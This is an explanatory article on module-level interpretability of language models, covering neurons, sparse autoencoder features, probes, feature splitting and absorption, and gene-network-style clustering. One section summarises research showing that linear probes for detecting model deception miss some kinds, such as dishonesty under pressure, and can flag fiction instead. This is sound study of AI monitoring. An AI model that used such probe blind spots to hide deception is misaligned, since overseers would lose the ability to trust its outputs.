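# Module-level analysis of neural network activations and the variation within categories that single-unit probes miss

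## Neurons, features, probes and modules

Module-level analysis studies neural networks by measuring groups of internal units together instead of one unit at a time. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying the inner computations of networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Most research in the field concerns transformer language models, which take in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next token. Researchers often ask whether one unit inside such a model tracks a category of input, such as programming or grammatical agreement. With module-level analysis, they also ask whether inputs within one category draw on different groups of units.

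### The activation matrix

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLP expands the vector it receives into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each of them, and projects the result back to the original length. A neuron is one entry in that longer list, and its activation is its value for a given token. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

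Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, typically reserve the word "neuron" for places where the architecture makes individual coordinates special, as the MLP's element-by-element nonlinearity does. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no such special coordinates. One could rotate all its coordinates, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and have an equivalent model. So it makes sense to ask what MLP neuron 417 responds to, but coordinate 417 of the residual stream is an arbitrary axis.

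To see many units at once, researchers run a set of inputs through the model and arrange the recorded values in an activation matrix, with one row per unit and one column per input. The values in this small example are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Unit | Short story | Fairy tale | Contract | Legal notice | Sorting function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
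| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

A row shows when one unit is active, and a column shows the state of the recorded units on one input. Real matrices are much larger. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 14,336 neurons in each layer.

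A neuron has a value at every token of a text, so researchers must choose how to reduce those values to the single number in each cell. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, average the absolute value of a neuron's standardised activation over all the tokens. Shilov and colleagues use only the value at the final token, the position from which the model predicts what comes next. Averaging suits topics and styles but obscures anything that happens at a single word, while a final-token value relates to only one prediction. Two analyses of the same model can therefore differ before any grouping algorithm is applied.

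### From neurons to features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and this makes it harder to read categories off the matrix. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a high value in that neuron's row could indicate any of the four. The Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons seemed to fire on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes the problem as widespread.

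The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, and on the usual linear account each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. When features with directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active. There is little interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then seldom active together.

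Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero) to filter out interference. When the features were dense, the trained network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Two axes cannot line up with five directions, so a neuron lying along either axis would respond to several features at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing dimensions, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features at any moment than neurons,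 far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns in which they can combine. The last inequality matters for modules because a category may correspond to a pattern rather than a single feature.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with an example. A model has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The team had tried to train language models without superposition, but found that the neurons stayed polysemantic and turned to decomposing the activations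 of ordinary trained models instead.

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the $i$-th direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly it is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. An encoder computes the $f_i$ and a decoder adds up the directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sizes of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. From here on, "feature" means one of these $f_i$ or the corresponding output of a transcoder, a variant that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

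One feature from that work responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a neuron-by-neuron search would have missed the feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

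Features also have drawbacks. The reconstructions in Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which can leave up to 35% unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The case for abandoning neurons has also weakened. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons measured MLPs after the final projection, where coordinates are not special. Measuring before that projection reduced the number of units needed to reproduce subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of about 100. With a better attribution method as well, around 200 neurons were enough, which is comparable to SAE features. Agreement is a narrow task, and the result does not show that individual neurons are monosemantic, but it makes both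 neurons and features reasonable starting points for building modules. "Unit" below covers both.

### Probes, attribution and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a label from activations. They run labelled inputs through the model, collect the activation vectors, fit the classifier on some and test it on the rest. A sparse probe can give non-zero weight to at most $k$ units, so with $k=1$ it is a single-unit probe. In the table above, a threshold on unit A separates writing from code without error. Probing does not change the network, so a successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not whether the model uses it.

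Attribution estimates that use. Shilov and colleagues score a neuron with activation $h$ on an input $x$ as

$$a = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y}\mid x)}{\partial h}\,\right|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the token that the model considers most likely. The derivative measures how sensitive the log-probability of that token is to the neuron, and multiplying by $h$ estimates the effect of taking the activation all the way down to zero. A neuron with activation 2 and derivative 0.3 scores 0.6. One backward pass through the network yields scores for every neuron, which is what makes ten million prompts feasible. But the estimate is a straight-line approximation to a curved function, and it can be wrong for large changes.

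In ablation, the researcher removes a unit's contribution, runs the rest of the model, and compares the new output with the old one. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that setting activations to zero can cause disruptions that never occur naturally, so some of the damage may come from the intervention itself. To ablate a feature, the researcher subtracts its term from the sum. When Bricken and colleagues did this with the Arabic-script feature, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse.

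### What counts as a module

A module is a group of units that are active or influential together across many inputs. In the table, B and C rise and fall together, and so do D and E. Researchers often summarise a module with a module score, which is one number per input. The score can be, for example, the mean activation of the module's members (0.75 for B and C on the short story) or their first principal component, the weighted sum that captures most of the group's variation.

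Grouping neurons by activity gives different groups from grouping them by influence, because neurons can be active together without affecting the output. Yu and colleagues define a function module by activity, as a set of neurons paired with the texts on which those neurons are strongly active. Shilov and colleagues use influence instead, and their "communities" are neurons that attribution repeatedly picks out on the same prompts.

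A module is a statistical finding about a trained model, whereas an architectural block, such as a layer or an attention head, is part of the design and exists before training starts. Modules can cut across blocks. One community in Shilov and colleagues, which promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an", has six neurons in six different layers. A mixture-of-experts model contains several MLPs side by side, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Designers set the boundaries between experts too, and a module might sit inside one expert or span many. Calling a group of units a circuit is a stronger claim than calling it a module. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse graph whose directed edges carry causal influence from unit to unit, and they treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Their circuit for naming a state capital includes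 a step from a city to its state, whereas a module only lists its units, in no order.

Some studies group neurons by the tasks they contribute to rather than by co-activity. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from 46 tasks in named cognitive domains and uses attribution to select the neurons most closely tied to each. Removing the language neurons disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%, which is good evidence of specialisation between domains. But the groups are based on the researchers' labels, so a division within a task that nobody had labelled beforehand would not show up as separate groups.

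### Differences within a category, and three separate claims

The label "writing" may cover creative, formal and professional writing, which a model may handle differently. Within-category heterogeneity means systematic differences of this kind, where inputs with the same label produce different internal activity. A subtype is a group of inputs within the category that share a distinct pattern of activity. In the table, unit A has a high value for all four pieces of writing, while B and C are active only on the stories and D and E only on the legal texts. Yu and colleagues report that when they ask for 20 modules instead of 10, a general writing module is replaced by creative, formal and professional ones.

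Arguments for module-level analysis tend to conflate three claims. The existence claim is that units form groups more tightly than chance would produce. Testing it requires a null model, meaning data or groupings scrambled to remove the structure of interest. The causal claim is that the groups contribute to the model's output. Establishing this requires ablation or some other intervention, because co-activity is not enough. Texts on one subject share vocabulary, so units that detect "hereinafter" and "indemnify" will fire together even if nothing downstream combines them. The subtype claim is that modules reveal divisions within a category that other methods miss.

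Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. The "an" community passes causal tests, but nearly all its prompts pose the same small grammatical problem, so it offers no evidence of subtypes. The three writing modules do suggest subtypes, but through activation patterns rather than interventions. Even a convincing module would not show that single-unit probes miss a subtype, because a single unit might also detect it. In the table, unit B alone separates the stories from the contracts.

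## How a probe or a single neuron can hide differences within a category

One unit was enough to separate the stories from the contracts in the table because the invented values contained no noise. Real activations are noisy, and a slightly larger invented example lets us calculate how much noise hinders this separation. In this example, a category has two equally common subtypes, A and B. A researcher records twenty units, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on inputs outside the category. Ten of them, the A units, have a mean of 1 on inputs of subtype A and 0 on all other inputs. The ten B units respond the same way to subtype B. The noise is normally distributed and, for now, independent between units.

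### Two subtypes with the same score

A linear probe for the category computes a score $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. Training sets the weights $w_i$ so that inputs inside the category score higher than inputs outside it. A and B inputs have the same label, and swapping the A units with the B units would leave the training problem unchanged, so the best weights are all equal. If every weight is 1, A and B inputs both score 10 on average, though an A input's score comes entirely from the A units and a B input's score entirely from the B units.

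The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUC, the chance that a random member of one group gets a higher value than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two random draws has $\sqrt{2}$ times the spread of one draw. The probe's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, which puts the category 2.2 standard deviations above everything else, for an AUC of 0.94. For A against B the AUC is exactly 0.5. The twenty activations still contain the difference, but adding them up discards it.

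The cancellation is exact only because A and B are equally common and equally strong. If A makes up 80% of the category, and the researcher fits the probe by linear discriminant analysis (a standard way to fit a linear classifier) to equal numbers of inputs inside and outside the category, the weights favour the A units by about 0.62 to 0.38. The score now partly separates A from B, with an AUC of 0.76, but it detects B less well than before. Its AUC against outside inputs is 0.97 for A and 0.88 for B, a gap that the overall AUC of 0.95 doesn't show.

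Deception by language models seems to be one such varied category. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements after either an honest or a dishonest instruction and trained probes to detect which instruction it had received. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of other kinds of deception. A probe trained with a generic pair of instructions had a mean AUC of 0.689, and the best single probe overall reached 0.721. When they chose the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at specific types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, the mean rose to 0.797. On one dataset, where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned, the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe aimed at dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

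The 0.797 is too favourable because the team chose each winner after seeing the test results, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The jump from 0.374 to 0.697 is harder to explain by this selection. On nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore contained the information that the generic probe missed, although a probe trained on a specific dataset can also rely on quirks of that dataset.

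### One unit or the mean of ten

Suppose the researcher now wants to tell A from B. A single A unit has $d = 1$, which gives an AUC of about 0.76. The same unit is worse at detecting the whole category, with an AUC of 0.63, because it does no better than chance on B inputs. A search for "the category neuron" would therefore give all twenty units the same low score.

The alternative is a module score, here the mean of $m$ A units. If every pair of them has noise correlation $r$, the variance of the sum consists of $m$ variances of 1 and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

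$$\frac{m + m(m-1)r}{m^2} = \frac{1+(m-1)r}{m}$$

The distance between A and B is still 1, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{2\,(1+(m-1)r)}}\right)$$

With ten units and independent noise, the variance is 0.1 and the AUC is about 0.99. With a noise correlation of $r = 0.3$, the variance rises to 0.37 and the AUC falls to about 0.88.

| Units averaged | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ |
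|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 20 | >0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 100 | >0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The gain levels off because the variance of the mean cannot fall below $r$, however many units it includes. At $r = 0.3$, averaging any number of units reduces the variance no more than averaging $1/r \approx 3.3$ independent ones would, and the AUC does not rise above 0.90. Some correlation is likely in practice, because units respond together to the length of a text or its vocabulary, and averaging does not remove that shared variation.

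The ceiling applies to one module's mean. A researcher with both modules can do better by subtracting the B mean from the A mean, which doubles the distance between the subtypes. If all twenty units share the same noise, the subtraction also cancels most of it, leaving a variance of $2(1-r)/m = 0.14$ and an AUC above 0.999. If the noise is shared only within each module, the AUC is 0.95.

### Other ways to find A and B

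These results do not prove that modules are necessary, because other methods would also separate the subtypes. A probe trained on subtype labels would give the A units positive weights and the B units negative ones, and with independent noise it would reach an AUC above 0.999. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would find the same contrast without labels. Among inputs in the category, the variance is 6 along the A-minus-B direction and 1 in every other direction. Clustering the inputs directly would also work, since the centres of the two subtypes are 4.5 standard deviations apart and an ideal dividing line would put about 99% of inputs on the correct side. Comparing one unit with the mean of ten also favours the mean.

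Unlike the subtype probe, modules need no subtype labels, which researchers won't have for subtypes they haven't thought of. Within the category, two A units have a correlation of 0.2 because both rise on A inputs, while an A unit and a B unit have a correlation of −0.2. An algorithm that groups correlated units can recover the two sets from these correlations alone. Principal components and clustering don't need labels either, but modules are easier to read. A principal component assigns a weight to every unit in the model, and a cluster of inputs comes with no list of the units that set it apart, while modules give the researcher two short lists to examine. A sparse probe also gives a short list, but *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that with an $L_1$ penalty it selects arbitrarily among correlated units. With only twenty tidy units, a principal component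 would also be easy to read, so modules have this advantage over principal components only when there are many more units.

### Neurons with several meanings

Each unit in the example responds to one subtype. A neuron that responded to both would detect the category well but be useless for telling A from B, and a one-line description of it would probably mention only the category. Liu and colleagues looked for neurons with mixed responses like this. They collected the texts that most strongly activated a neuron, had a language model list every condition that might explain the activation, split the list into single conditions, and clustered those by meaning. One neuron's conditions fell into one cluster about causation and another about prepositions.

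The average neuron had between 2.2 and 2.5 clusters of explanations in the sampled layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and between 4.5 and 5.5 in those of Llama-3.1-8B. These counts are rough because they depend on which explanations the language model listed and on the clustering settings, and a cluster may not correspond to a real subtype. Still, they suggest that a neuron usually needs more than one description.

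### Feature splitting

SAE features are meant to solve the problem of mixed neurons, but a single feature can also miss members of a category. One reason is feature splitting, in which a property that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. A researcher looking for the best single punctuation feature might find the one for commas and conclude that the model represents punctuation poorly.

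Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with sparse probes. The probes predicted the first letter of a word from activations in Gemma-2-2B, using features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. The researchers let the probe use one more feature at a time and tracked its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that are correct) and recall (the share of correct words that are flagged). They counted a split whenever one more feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, adding a second feature raised the score sharply. One of the two features responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and the other to tokens starting with a capital. For N, adding features hardly changed the score.

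Chanin and colleagues do not regard this sort of splitting as a problem in itself, since the parts are still easy to identify. Splitting can even reveal subtypes. In the small language model with the Arabic-script feature, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The last of these shows that a single feature can find a subtype nobody had labelled beforehand, although someone still had to notice that the three features belonged together.

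### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where another feature that responds to variants of "short" was active instead.

They compared the direction of the "short" feature with that of a linear probe for "starts with S" to find out whether the feature had taken over the spelling information. The cosine similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on "short", the "short" feature was about five times as active as the main feature typically was, so it contributed about the same amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the probe's direction from the feature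 and ablated what remained, the effect disappeared.

The sparsity penalty causes this. "Short" always starts with S, so the two properties form a hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child. An ideal dictionary would represent the word with two active features, one for each property. If each has strength 1, the $L_1$ penalty for the pair is 2. A dictionary can reconstruct the same activation with one feature that points along the sum of the two directions. If the directions are perpendicular and every feature's direction has length 1, this single feature needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about 1.41 with no loss of accuracy. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short".

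Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four properties, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space, and an SAE with four features. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made property 1 occur only when property 0 did. The feature for property 0 stopped activating whenever property 1 was present, and the feature for property 1 pointed along the sum of the two properties' directions. The features for the other two properties were unaffected.

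To measure absorption in real SAEs, they looked for words on which every first-letter feature was inactive but the linear probe was still correct. They counted a case as absorption if ablation showed that one other feature was clearly the most important and that feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases in which several features absorb the information together or the main feature is only weakly active. It also cannot be measured beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the spelling information to another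 token, and ablating the original one has little effect.

Spelling is a convenient test because every label is known, but these results don't show how often a feature for "legal text" fails to activate on wills. The toy experiment needed only a hierarchy, though, and most categories with subtypes are hierarchies. Absorption also causes problems for modules built from features. Parent and child features are never active on the same token, so an algorithm that groups units active together would not normally group them unless it pooled activity over longer stretches of text.

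Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which the children disappear into the parent. They consider an input on which $k$ children of one parent are active together, such as apple, banana and pear under fruit. Each child differs from the shared family direction by a residual of size $\alpha$. Giving each child its own feature costs $k\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active feature. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $k\alpha^2$. The parent alone is cheaper when

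$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

so similar children (small $\alpha$) merge more easily. On synthetic data the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 conditions tested. At $k = 1$ the threshold is infinite, which means that this mechanism cannot merge subtypes that never occur together. A dictionary might still merge them because it has too few features to go round.

Several groups have tried to prevent absorption during training. *C²R* (2026) traces both splitting and absorption to sparsity penalties that treat each input separately, and adds a term that rewards consistent use of features across a batch. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text, and reports less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Both papers report that absorption is reduced, not eliminated, so if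 a feature does not activate on an input, that is still only weak evidence that the property is absent.

### Low feature sensitivity

Absorption is one way a feature can miss inputs it ought to detect. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure such misses regardless of cause. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 activating snippets, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the feature, so a bad description could not distort the result.

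The test was applied to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 were active on five or fewer of their ten new texts, and 23 of those were active on two or fewer. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because a feature that is active on 75% of such texts overall would be active on five or fewer out of ten about 8% of the time. It would almost never be active on two or fewer.

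The low scores could also have come from bad imitations, so human raters compared new texts with the original snippets without knowing where each had come from. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The trend held across seven SAE designs. These averages cover only features that were reasonably common and still active on shortened snippets, a filter that removed 79% of the features in the widest SAEs.

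A feature can have high sensitivity without covering its whole category, because the test generates only texts like those that already activate the feature. If a "programming" feature activates only on Python, the original snippets and their imitations will all be Python, so the feature can score 1.0 without responding to C code. In the two-subtype example, the test would generate only A texts for an A unit. Sensitivity therefore detects scattered misses but can fail to show that a feature leaves out an entire subtype.

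### Probes and correlated properties

A probe can also do well on a category by detecting another property that often occurs with it. Suppose 90% of the programming texts in a dataset contain semicolons, and only 10% of the other texts do. A probe that detects only semicolons is right 90% of the time, but it misses every Python script written without them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that researchers are prone to confirmation bias here, because they chose the concept and tend to assume that a successful probe has captured it.

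In the best-known case, a probe that predicts grammatical category may only have memorised which words are nouns, because many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech. Control tasks are meant to detect this. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how researchers assign a random label to each word type and train the probe on those labels instead. The random labels have no linguistic content, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words, and its success on the real labels is weaker evidence that the activations encode grammatical category.

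Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of the probe by using a regression, which they call an "encoding probe", to predict the activations from properties of the input. They fit it with every property and again with one left out. The increase in unexplained variance measures what the omitted property contributes beyond the others. Leaving out grammar increased the unexplained variance in both BERT, an older text model, and the speech model wav2vec2, so word identity did not account for everything that grammar seemed to explain. Leaving out word information increased it more.

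Decoding accuracy was a poor guide to these contributions. In the top layers of a version of wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds with some success, yet the sounds explained almost none of the variance. One limit of the method is that it could mistakenly credit grammar with anything about a word that is missing from the standard word vectors Shen and colleagues used. The results are also correlational, like those of any probe.

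Deception probes have the same problem. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested one suspected confound, entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing everything correlated with entropy from the activations barely changed the probes' performance in any of 12 combinations of model and dataset, which rules out entropy as the confound. The paper suggests that the probes may be detecting style instead, because deceptive answers tended to be shorter and to hedge more.

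Modules are just as vulnerable to confounding. If the A texts in the two-subtype example were longer than the B texts, ten units that track length would behave exactly like the A units. Averaging them would raise the AUC from 0.76 to 0.99, but the average would measure length rather than subtype.

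## Building modules from correlated activations

A researcher has to find the ten units before asking whether they track subtype or length. This is done in a fixed order: choose the units, inputs and token positions, normalise the recorded values, measure how similar each pair of units is, turn the similarities into a network, divide the network into groups, and give every input a score for every group. Most of this method comes from genetics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in many tissue samples and look for genes whose activity rises and falls together. In a language model, units take the place of genes, and texts that of samples. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) apply what they call the "guilt-by-association" logic of gene modules to attention heads. They reason that components that respond together to changes in the data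 probably share a function.

### Units, inputs and token positions

Comparing every pair of units takes a lot of memory and computation. *WGCNA* (Langfelder and Horvath, 2008), which describes the standard software for gene networks, estimates that $n$ nodes require on the order of $n^2$ memory and $n^3$ computation. For the 239,616 MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B, a full similarity matrix has about 57 billion entries, or 230 gigabytes at four bytes each. The software can sort genes into rough blocks, find modules inside each block, and then merge modules whose summaries are highly correlated. With blocks of 7,000, an ordinary computer could handle 50,000 genes. Another option is to keep fewer units, such as those in one layer, although that rules out modules that span layers.

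Any filter on the units affects what the modules can show. The *WGCNA package FAQ* advises against selecting genes by how strongly their expression differs with a sample trait. The equivalent mistake here would be keeping only the units that best separate the category from other texts. Those units tend to respond to the category as a whole, and the filter would discard many that respond to only one subtype. Filtering by how much a unit varies within the category is safer.

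Each input should come from a different text. A thousand tokens from ten documents are much less informative than one token from each of a thousand documents, because tokens from the same document share its subject and style. Token positions should also be comparable. If some prompts end in a comma and others in a noun, units that detect commas will form a module, and the researcher may mistake that module for a subtype.

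Normalisation is less important at this stage because the Pearson correlation, the usual measure of similarity, already subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Standardising matters more later, when the researcher averages units into a score and a unit with large values would otherwise dominate. Standardising doesn't protect against outliers, however. If two unrelated units both reach 30 standard deviations on the same single input out of 1,000, their correlation is about 0.47, almost all of it due to that input. The gene software offers more robust measures, including the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of values.

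### Activation, co-activation or attribution

The value recorded for each unit can be its activation, a binary indicator of whether it was active, or its attribution. Raw activations keep the most information and need only a forward pass. They also include units that are active without affecting the output, which is a drawback when looking for mechanisms but not necessarily when looking for subtypes.

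Binary co-activation records only whether two units were active on the same input. It suits sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on most inputs, and it isn't sensitive to extreme values. It also saves storage, because pairs that are never active together don't need a stored count. But it discards differences in how strongly the units activate. For normally distributed values, splitting each unit at its median lowers a correlation of 0.2 to about 0.13. The result also depends on the cut-off for "active", which has no natural value for neurons that are rarely exactly zero.

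Attribution restricts the analysis to units that seem to matter for the prediction, which can make a large difference to the results. Shilov and colleagues built neuron communities from a million prompts using eight scoring methods, each selecting the top five neurons per layer. They measured coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one community passed their causal tests. Coverage was 9.94% for the product of activation and gradient, 6.31% for the gradient alone, and between 2.53% and 2.74% for three scores based on activation alone. When they shuffled neurons between the attribution-based communities, coverage was 2.91%, still slightly higher than with any of the three activation scores.

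This is strong evidence for attribution if the goal is to find groups that control the next token. But the causal tests measure effects on the next token, so they favour a score that estimates those effects. The shuffled communities also had an advantage over the activation-based ones, because they consisted of neurons that attribution had already picked out. Attribution can be the worse choice for finding subtypes, because a unit that distinguishes a story from a contract may have little influence on the next token when both continue with "the". A researcher who wants to know how inputs differ internally can reasonably begin with activations and test for causal effects afterwards.

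### Why correlations must stay within the category

Suppose a researcher pools programming texts with an equal number of other texts. Two units have no relationship within either group, but both are higher on programming by 2 standard deviations. Measured from the overall average, both units sit at +1 in one group and −1 in the other. The product of the two group means is +1 in both cases, so the covariance is 1. Each unit's variance is 1 from noise plus 1 from the difference between the groups, so the correlation is $1/2 = 0.5$. For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, the general formula is

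$$r = \frac{\delta^2}{4+\delta^2}$$

Any two units that respond to programming gain a correlation in this way, so a clustering algorithm will put them all in one large "programming" module. This module matches a label the researcher already had and hides any finer structure within it.

A variation on the two-subtype example shows how much pooling conceals. Suppose all twenty units also rise by 2 on every input in the category, half of the inputs come from outside the category, and the rest are split evenly between subtypes A and B. In the pooled data, two A units correlate at 0.63 and an A unit correlates with a B unit at 0.53, so the two groups look almost like one. Within the category, these correlations are +0.2 and −0.2, and the groups are clearly distinct.

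The remedy is to use only inputs from the category or, if the analysis covers several categories, to subtract each unit's mean within each category before correlating. This within-category centring removes the differences that the labels already explain but keeps those between subtypes, because the subtypes are unlabelled. The A units correlate at 0.2 because their means shift by 1 between A and B inputs, for which the formula gives $1/5$. A shift in means also produced the correlation of 0.5 between the programming units.

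Geneticists work the same way when they look for differences within one type of cell. *A multi-stage soft computing framework for complex disease modelling and decision support* (2026) built a network from only endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, and found nine gene modules. It then scored the modules in subpopulations of those cells, and one subpopulation had a distinct profile. In *MODA*, Li, Brown and colleagues (2016) showed the danger of pooling samples by simulating 500 genes in five separate groups. When they added samples that made two of the groups correlate, those two merged into one.

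Mislabelled inputs can have the same effect. If one in ten "legal" texts is really something else, and two unrelated units both shift by 2 standard deviations on those texts, the units correlate at 0.26, which is stronger than the real subtype correlation of 0.2. Any property that varies among the texts can also create correlations. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) lists individuals' age, the surrounding temperature and technical differences between laboratories as causes of correlated gene activity. For texts, the equivalents include length, formatting and source website.

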